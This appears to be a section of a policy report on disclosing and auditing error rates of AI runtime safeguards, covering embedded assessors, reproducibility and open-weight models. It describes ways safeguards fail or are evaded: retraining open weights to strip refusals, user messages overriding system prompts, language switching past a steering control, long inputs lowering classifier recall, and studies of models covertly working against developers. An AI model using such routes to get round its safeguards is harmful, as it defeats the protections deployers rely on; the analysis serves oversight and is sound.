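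The index would be an imperfect guide to safeguards even if the scores rose, because its indicators reward disclosure. A company could get credit for reporting that a classifier misses half of all harmful requests. That is the right incentive for transparency, but a deployer who mistook the score for a safety rating could choose the wrong product.

In 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, published draft recommendations to help companies decide what to disclose about AI in financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so their article is sympathetic. They focus largely on investors, who need to know where a company's risks are concentrated and who is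 responsible for them. They write that an AI system's benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors.

A classifier's false-positive rate would probably mean little to most investors too, so these recommendations are unlikely to lead companies to disclose operating ranges. But their test for what to include works well for runtime controls. Information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. The share of harmless toxicology questions that a classifier blocks is clearly material to a toxicology lab, and a gap in detection rates between racial groups is clearly material to a child safety team. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to use the same methods from year to year and standard formats that allow comparison with competitors. Anthropic's classifier figures don't yet meet that standard, because some are based on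 sessions and others on queries.

### Whether the law should require more detail

The case for more detail follows from the aims of the state laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government gets the means to check their claims. The report identifies how much detail frameworks should contain as one of the main choices California still has to make, and calls for a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Some of its contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

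Evaluators can verify a developer's claim about a safeguard only if it is specific enough to test. An evaluator with access could check whether a classifier catches 78% of harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, but not whether it is "appropriate". Legislatures that want verifiable claims should therefore seek numbers, and should at least require developers to state the test population and model version for each one.

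The largest developers can afford to disclose basic error rates, so the common objection that this kind of rule costs too much is weak in their case. They have over $500 million in revenue and already need these figures to set their own thresholds. Running 10,000 harmless prompts through a classifier is cheap for a company that has trained a frontier model. Yearly audits cost more, and so does measuring recall, because people have to find and label harmful cases. A startup that adds a probe to an open-weight model might struggle to pay for both. That is a good reason to keep the revenue limit, and SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies.

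Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some details than to reject disclosure altogether. A competitor could learn a lot from a classifier's training examples, but almost nothing from the share of harmless medical questions it blocks. The state laws already let developers redact trade secrets, but developers judge for themselves what they need to redact, and outside Illinois no independent reader routinely checks those judgments.

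The most serious objection is that a law could lock in immature measures. *Trust but Verify* calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench ineffective policies while late ones leave people exposed. If a law had capped refusals at 0.1% on WildChat, for example, developers would have tuned their products to that dataset. Users would have learned little from the official figure about what to expect, since Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers with that same rate on WildChat differed almost twofold on real traffic. Steering is even less ready for a fixed measure because steering strengths have no common unit.

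This argument is strong against writing a particular benchmark or pass mark into a statute, but much weaker against requiring developers to report their own measurements in a standard form, with the counts behind each percentage. Recall and false-positive rates have had settled definitions for decades, and a regulator could revise the form each year without an amendment to the law. Article 13 similarly requires accuracy metrics without specifying which ones. This lets providers choose flattering metrics, so a standard form should also require them to explain their choice.

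Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list, or taxonomy, that would help with those explanations. It would cover the points in a model's life where developers make value judgements that look like technical decisions. Each developer would have to place its own decisions on the list and give the principles behind them. The Office could see which developers were outliers and challenge their reasons, but it wouldn't dictate the decisions.

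One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% when refusals count as successes and 40% when they count as failures. Counting them as successes is the cautious choice for judging danger, and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but a reader could easily mistake the score for a plain measurement.

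Runtime controls involve many judgements of this kind, such as whether missing an attack is worse than blocking a biologist, whether blocking a penetration tester counts as a mistake, and how much accuracy to give up for safer behaviour. A shared list would make it obvious when a developer had never explained one of these decisions. It would also largely avoid the objection about immature measures, because a developer can explain how it set a threshold even if nobody agrees on the best way to test it.

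Explanations alone wouldn't be enough for a deployer. Two developers could both write that they prioritize catching attacks over avoiding false alarms, while one blocks 1% of harmless chemistry questions and the other blocks 20%. The taxonomy would be far more useful if each entry for a runtime control included the control's measured error rates.

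## Whether outsiders can check and reproduce a published range

A deployer who reads that a classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests has to trust that the developer calculated the rate correctly, that another team would get a similar result, and that the same classifier is still running. Outsiders can check all three, but each check needs a different kind of access. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices, but neither has announced that these assessors will check the settings of a runtime control.

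### Three checks and the access they need

An auditor can confirm a published figure from the developer's records if they include the raw test results, the label and score for each case, and the calculation of the percentage. The auditor also needs to see unpublished tests, because a developer could run five and report only the best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did similar work for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using a private version of the report and extensive non-public data that Anthropic shared. METR accepted the company's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but disputed part of its reading of the evidence, because METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

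Repeating a measurement takes more access. An outsider has to run the same model version on the same prompts, with the control off and at several settings. Ordinary customers can't do this because the settings are on the company's servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting cybersecurity and biosecurity testers use models with and without safety mitigations. That comparison can show what a control does at its current setting, but finding a range requires testing several settings. If the test data can't leave the developer, as with child abuse images, the outsider has to run the test where the data is held.

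A user can check whether the documented control is still running by sending the same harmless requests every week and counting the blocks. If the published false-positive rate on those requests is 2%, about 480 of them give an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. If the rate is 0.05%, the user needs nearly 20,000. The user can send fewer requests if they are borderline, because a small change to the classifier will change its decisions on those first. Recall is much harder for a user to check, since sending harmful requests could get the account banned. Counting blocks also doesn't work for a hidden control, like the first version of Fable 5's limits on AI development, because it produces none.

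Good test results also don't show where a control is running. The Next Web reported that Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, the same month that the gap in coverage of contractor chats began. Neither an auditor checking the classifiers' test records nor an outsider repeating the tests would have found the gap. Finding it required comparing the list of protected traffic with the list of all traffic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about monitors, which may not cover every deployment. This is a good reason to put assessors inside companies instead of just sending them a finished model.

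### The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six staff can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

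A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. One of the four, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes its access as not comparable to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

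| Assessor | Subject | Relevance to runtime controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Not a stated focus |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably a second test of its monitors | The monitor test comes closest |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Partial |
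| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Little |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Little |

None of these descriptions mentions detection thresholds or steering strengths. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, which limits the initial focus to models "during training and internal use". That focus therefore seems to exclude classifiers that screen customers' requests. METR's monitor test is the most relevant because a monitor is a detector, and METR could measure its recall and false-positive rate at several thresholds.

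OpenAI has at least named its safeguards as something outsiders should test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September priorities include "grey box" testing, in which assessors have partial inside knowledge of a system. They would try to bypass the safeguards and check whether these still block dangerous help with cyberattacks and biology. The same document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test and that states its conditions, assumptions and limits. A properly documented operating range would meet that definition.

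Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This is convincing for claims that a model won't try to escape human control, which nobody has a settled way to measure, but much less so for claims about runtime controls. An assessor with access could check in an afternoon whether a classifier flags 2% of a given set of 1,000 harmless prompts. It would be sensible to start auditing with operating ranges while researchers develop ways to test the harder claims.

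### What the assessors can publish

The terms have improved since 2025, when OpenAI's sample contracts required its written approval before an assessor published anything. These are the main restrictions now:

| Assessor | Redactions | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic can remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did and whether the findings depended on it | No veto for Anthropic |
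| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | No published results on internal-only models |

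OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and its September principles would give developers time to fix the problems found before the findings are published. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December and Apollo's lasts four months, so neither has produced a report yet. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the deal.

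Boero (2026) put the right to publish without a veto in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but that right is worth less if the evidence is missing. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

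Anthropic's reason was that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That reason would hardly apply to a classifier's false-positive rate, but a right to remove "non-public information" could cover almost any setting the developer hasn't already published. An agreement to check an operating range should therefore list in advance what the developer can't redact, such as the test population, the model version and whether the assessor's result matched the developer's. The assessor could then publish, for example, that its false-positive rates were within one percentage point of the developer's on every test, even if the threshold stayed secret.

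Readers also need to know what conditions an assessor worked under. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for these conditions, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It covers the independence, access and transparency of an evaluation, so an assessor could meet it while testing something of no use to deployers. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, and will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. For a runtime control, the most important of these requests would be one to change the control's setting.

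### Applying a disclosure policy to failure thresholds

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, give attackers meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and, for public systems, publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. Most weaknesses in safeguards count as behavioural flaws, and Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice of them.

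This split works well for failure thresholds:

| Failure threshold | Category | Sensible disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A biology classifier misses most dangerous requests above a certain length, and retraining would fix it | Security vulnerability | Tell the developer, then publish within 60 days |
| The same weakness, with no known fix | Outside the security definition | Publish that recall falls on long inputs, but withhold the length |
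| Above a certain steering strength, a model's summaries contain invented facts | Behavioural flaw | Publish immediately |
| A steering vector that reduces unsafe tool calls barely works in Hindi | Usually a behavioural flaw | Publish after a short notice |

As the second row shows, the 60-day rule awkwardly covers only weaknesses that a developer can fix, even though those that nobody can fix are more dangerous. Transluce can still withhold the details of an unfixable weakness under an exception for information that would do more harm than good. It seems right to withhold the exact length but still disclose that the problem exists, since deployers could respond by splitting long inputs or adding another check.

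The Hindi case is harder because an attacker can learn which language to use from the same sentence that is meant to warn deployers in India. Transluce's policy is to consider whether keeping a flaw private would help or harm public safety. Switching languages is an obvious thing to try and takes almost no effort, so secrecy would probably give very little protection.

Transluce's policy has an exception for binding agreements, so an assessor working inside a company might find a failure threshold and be unable to publish it on the usual schedule.

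### What has to stay the same

Access doesn't help much if the assessor can't set up the same test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's work at Anthropic, EconoTimes reported: expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For a steering range, a developer would have to record at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
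| Model version | The exact set of parameters, including any fine-tuning |
| Layer | Where the software adds the vector, and to which tokens |
| Vector scaling | The vector's length, or the rule for rescaling it |
| System prompt | The full text |
| Sampling | How much randomness the model uses to pick tokens, the maximum answer length and the number of answers per prompt |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits for parameters and activations, plus the hardware and software |
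| Test set | The prompts, or a digital fingerprint if they are secret |
| Judge model | Its version and full instructions |

A detector needs most of the same entries, with its threshold in place of the steering strength. A fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that the developer hasn't replaced a secret test set with an easier one.

Repeating the same test won't give exactly the same result, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. PRISM's final test of Llama-3.1-8B found unsafe calls in 42.8% of 800 steered responses. If someone reran the same prompts with fresh random choices, the result could differ by up to about 5 percentage points through chance. A result of 46% would therefore be consistent with PRISM's figure, but 55% would be good reason to ask what had changed. With new prompts, the gap could be wider. A developer should publish how much variation to expect from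 chance along with the figure, because otherwise developers and outsiders may argue over random differences.

### Variation from batching and quantization

Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds off each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI companies process users' requests in batches. The size of a batch can change the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

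Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, so a developer might use it for validation tests but not for ordinary traffic.

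Small differences can also affect overall scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. With no deliberate randomness, changing the batch size and the type and number of processors changed one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 9 percentage points and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The 9-point change is larger than the 5-point loss of accuracy that PRISM's rule allows, so in a bad case a change of hardware could determine whether a steering strength passes.

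Quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory and money, can have much larger effects. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, tested five quantization methods on five models. Storing parameters in 8 bits reduced accuracy by about 0.8% on average. With 4 bits, the loss reached 59% on some tasks with long inputs, and losses tended to be larger in languages other than English. The loss also depended heavily on the model. One 4-bit method lowered Llama-3.1-70B's performance on a task by 32% but left Qwen-2.5-72B almost unaffected.

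These three studies measured answers and accuracy, not steering vectors or classifiers, so they don't show how far a control's range would move. But detectors already perform worse on long inputs, and steering vectors often lose strength outside the language used to build them. A 4-bit model could have both problems. A developer who validated a control at 16 bits and then serves the model at 4 bits should treat the published range as untested for the 4-bit model.

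### When a range goes out of date

A developer can change a model or classifier on its servers without announcing a new release. Anthropic changed Fable 5's misuse classifiers at least twice in the model's first two months, counting only the changes it announced. Outside assessment is slower. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. That delay is reasonable for a long argument about catastrophic risk, but a classifier's threshold could change several times in that period.

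A versioned record would let readers see which control a figure describes. Here is an invented one for a steering control that reduces unsafe tool calls:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Tool-safety steering 3.2, live since 4 October |
| Model | Exact version number, with 8-bit parameters |
| Setting | Strength −1.5 at layer 18, with the scaling rule |
| Range | −0.5 to −2.0 passed, −2.5 cost too much accuracy, and nobody tested beyond that |
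| Test | 40 scenarios with 20 answers each, and a fingerprint of the prompts |
| Result | Unsafe calls fell from 31% to 12%, and a repeat should be within 5 points of each |
| Judge | Model version, instructions and rate of agreement with human graders |
| Coverage | All customer traffic, but not internal test accounts |
| Checked by | The developer on 1 October, and an outside assessor on 20 October |
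| Change from 3.1 | New vector, because the old one worked badly in Hindi |

The developer could then return the control's version number with every answer, whether or not the control had acted. Users would know which record applied, and attackers would learn little except when to start probing again. A developer could send the wrong number by mistake or on purpose, so an assessor with inside access should sometimes compare the numbers with the server logs. The developer should also keep old records online. Anthropic did not do this with the first description of Fable 5's hidden limits, which its revised card left out. Illinois's auditors could also use the old records from 2028, if the developer had cited the figures in its risk reports.

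Rerunning every test after every change would be wasteful, and developers would probably stop doing it. The amount of retesting should depend on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, retrained classifier or new steering vector | Rerun everything |
| New detection threshold | Recalculate the rates from the scores already on file |
| New strength within the tested range | Measure the effect and side effects at that strength |
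| New system prompt | Rerun the steering curve |
| New precision, hardware or serving software | Run a few hundred fixed prompts, then everything if the results are outside the tolerance |
| A successful new attack | Measure recall against that attack |
| New languages, tools or types of customer | Measure errors and side effects on the new traffic |
| Some traffic exempted from the control | Update the coverage entry the same day |

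Changing a detector's threshold doesn't affect its scores, so a developer who has kept the score for every test case can calculate recall and false-positive rates at any threshold in seconds. An auditor with those scores can do the same, which makes them the most useful record for a detector. Steering has no equivalent record, because the model has to write new answers at each strength.

A range should also have an expiry date, since attackers improve and users change even if the control stays the same. Three months would be reasonable for recall, because large developers already have to send summaries of internal risks to three US states about that often. Developers can probably run full tests of false-positive rates less often if they monitor the share of traffic the control flags and investigate sudden jumps.

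## Open-weight models and the limits of enforcement

When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use runtime controls such as a classifier, system prompt or steering vector, and at what settings. Anyone can test a published operating range on such a model, but nobody can make operators stay within it. Published ranges can therefore help careful operators, but they won't stop people who want the model without its safeguards.

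### What the developer gives up

Customers of a closed service can't switch off a classifier that runs on the company's servers. People who download a model get that classifier only if the developer releases it separately and they choose to install it. They do get any refusals the developer trained into the weights, but they can remove those too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese model and concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts.

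The developer also can no longer repair a safeguard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the open models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI couldn't then add protections or revoke access. Anthropic replaced weak classifiers on Fable 5 for every user at once, whereas OpenAI could only publish a better version of gpt-oss, which users would have to choose to adopt.

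How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also puts the general lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months. The gap can be larger for the most dangerous skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint US–UK test of another open model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

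### What OpenAI published with gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Newer open models have overtaken both, but these two are a useful case because OpenAI documented their safeguards in detail and later released a classifier that can run alongside them.

OpenAI calls its document a model card instead of a system card because other people will build the systems. The company tells developers that they may need extra safeguards to match the protection in its own products. It also recommends that they not show users the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) unless they filter or summarise it first. OpenAI deliberately didn't train the model to make its chain of thought look harmless, so that operators could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

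The gpt-oss model card reports refusal results by category, and they depend heavily on the test. For non-violent illicit requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers in 100% of cases on OpenAI's standard test but only 69.2% on a harder one with longer, more realistic conversations. An operator who saw only the first figure might not add a classifier.

OpenAI also reports a weakness in one runtime control, the system prompt. When a user's message tried to override the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b followed the system prompt in 78.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. OpenAI concludes that operators of gpt-oss may be less able to prevent jailbreaks with a system prompt than OpenAI is with o4-mini. Deployers need this kind of warning, and an attacker could have found the weakness in an afternoon without it.

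The card describes a test of what the model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI trained a private version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. Even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For an open model, this kind of test is more informative about misuse than any classifier's recall, because the people most likely to cause harm won't run the classifier.

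### The separate classifier

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers built from the two gpt-oss models. A deployer writes a content policy, and the classifier reasons about how it applies to a piece of text before labeling the text. The deployer can change what the classifier flags by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the classifiers for subtle kinds of harm, for developers who have too few examples to train their own classifier, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

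OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal classifier | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

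Accuracy on individual labels is higher than the figures in the first column, because OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were five and mistakes were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that about 86% of individual labels were right. With ten policies, it would be about 93%.

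The F1 scores are also hard to use because very different classifiers can have the same score. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR / (P + R). If a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts, a classifier with an F1 of 82.9% could catch 724 of them and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts, or catch 970 and wrongly flag about 370. A platform with two moderators might prefer the first classifier, and a children's platform would probably prefer the second. Neither can tell from OpenAI's report which one it is getting.

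The report also gives little detail on settings. Operators can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, but OpenAI gives no classification results for each level. It tested the models in 14 languages using exam questions, and concedes that this doesn't directly measure classification. Eight of the report's ten tables cover the models' use as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against but can't prevent. Testing a foreseeable misuse was sensible, but a deployer would have learned more from a few tables of precision and recall.

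One of the chatbot results matters for classification. In a test where user messages tried to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers robustness to such messages less important here because it recommends the classifier only for internal use. That seems to understate the risk, since a classifier has to read text from hostile users, some of whom may address instructions to it.

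OpenAI says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal version checks. Deployers who do the same have to work out on their own what threshold to set for the smaller classifiers, and any harmful post those classifiers miss never reaches gpt-oss-safeguard.

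### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was better than any earlier open model at several hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and that it gave selected security partners early access. The weights came out after 11 days. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying weights for safety.

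Z.ai said publicly that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests. But its model card on the sharing platform Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, has no refusal rates and recommends no classifier or other runtime control. The same card documents capability testing in enough detail, including sampling settings, time limits, network restrictions and even repairs to faulty benchmarks, that outsiders have a good chance of reproducing the scores.

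| | gpt-oss | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime controls recommended to operators | Extra safeguards where needed, filtered chains of thought, and later a separate classifier | None on the model card |
| Refusal results | By category, with and without jailbreaks | None on the model card |
| Tests after deliberate removal of refusals | Biology and hacking | None on the model card |
| Developer's power after release | OpenAI can't revoke access | Z.ai can't control use or changes |

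The difference in documentation is more troubling because GLM-5.3 is much more capable. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A business that downloads GLM-5.3 has more reason to add controls than a gpt-oss user had, but less information about which ones it needs.

### Easy testing, no enforcement

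CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 shows how much easier it is to test an open model than a closed one. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission. It chose the 8-bit version, which Z.ai seems to serve, and reproduced two of the company's benchmark scores to check that it had set the model up properly. To measure the full abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, CAISI needed versions with their outer safeguards disabled, which the public can't get.

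An outsider could also retest an open model at every strength on the developer's steering curve, including those that make its text incoherent. But Z.ai hadn't published any results on GLM-5.2's safeguards for CAISI to check.

Independent testers can also get results that seem to conflict. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. The most likely explanation is that the model reacts more to malicious wording than to the task itself. With only ten exploit tasks, its true refusal rate on that kind of work could still be as high as 26%, but an operator shouldn't rely on the model to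 refuse.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Such refusals help enforcement but make measurement harder, a problem closed developers could ease by giving more testers a version with adjustable controls. Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent remedy, because a licence or a warning can't enforce controls as a server can.

Z.ai's staged release is a partial compromise. For 11 days, the company could decide who used GLM-5.3 and withdraw access from anyone who misused it. Its partners could have used that time to measure safeguards and agree on recommended settings, which Z.ai could then have published with the weights. A delay can't preserve control after the weights are published, but it's a good opportunity to document the safe operating range of the safeguards.

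### Licences, hosts and deployers

A licence can require users to keep a safeguard running, but the main licences here don't. OpenAI released both gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell the software, and added a short usage policy. Neither the licence nor the policy requires gpt-oss users to run the gpt-oss-safeguard classifier.

GLM-5.3's licence is a little stricter. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, the terms closely follow the permissive MIT licence, with one extra condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could ask for a classifier's error rates, but the clause doesn't mention them.

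The clause also has large gaps. It exempts companies that build the model into a product for end users, and it doesn't apply to smaller hosts. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, is under the plain MIT licence, which requires no review. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times. Even a strict clause would work only against companies that Z.ai could identify and sue. A criminal running the model privately is hard to find and won't be deterred by copyright law.

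Hosting companies have more practical power. Some, like Hugging Face, distribute the weights. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* lists the model as not gated, so users don't need approval to download it. The platform could remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies people already have. Other hosts run the model for customers and can put a classifier in front of it, keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does.

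This second kind of host matters more as models grow. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 GB of memory, so it runs on a good laptop. A single 80 GB processor can hold gpt-oss-120b. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 GB at 8 bits each, so it would need at least ten of those processors. Many users will rent access instead, and their host could be required to publish the range of any control it runs. Quantized versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits, weaken this argument. Using 4 bits halves the memory, and Hugging Face already listed 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3.

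A business that runs an open-weight model itself takes over safety work that the developer would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, attack testing and policy enforcement among the business's responsibilities. Commercial pressure can help. An insurer or a large customer could insist that a supplier run a named classifier within its documented range, and an auditor could check the server logs. These arrangements reach respectable businesses, which are not the main source of deliberate misuse but still make mistakes worth preventing.

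### Open and modified models under EU law

The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight models that developers place on the EU market, but exempts free and open-source ones from some requirements. Their developers do not have to produce technical documentation for authorities or documentation for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline* notes that a model loses these exemptions if it counts as posing systemic risk. Developers of other open-source models can therefore omit the document most likely to tell deployers about a safeguard's limits, although those deployers depend on it more than a closed company's customers do.

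For open models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice commits signatories to safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning well enough for the way they release the model. It mentions data filtering and staged access as possible measures. On a fair reading, a signatory couldn't justify an open release by citing a classifier that users can leave out.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that many of the duties depend on a provider placing its model on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research and development. For an open-weight model, however, that release is also when the developer loses control of it. A regulator that finds a problem the next week can order the developer to withdraw the model, but the order won't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

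Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider, with duties limited to their changes. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training gpt-oss-120b, so if hours are a fair proxy, someone could spend nearly 700,000 more modifying it without reaching the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing. The threshold sensibly exempts small companies that adapt a model for customer service, but it also exempts nearly everyone who weakens a safeguard. It would be better to base safety duties on the effect of a change, such as a large drop in refusals, though a regulator would then need an agreed test of refusal.

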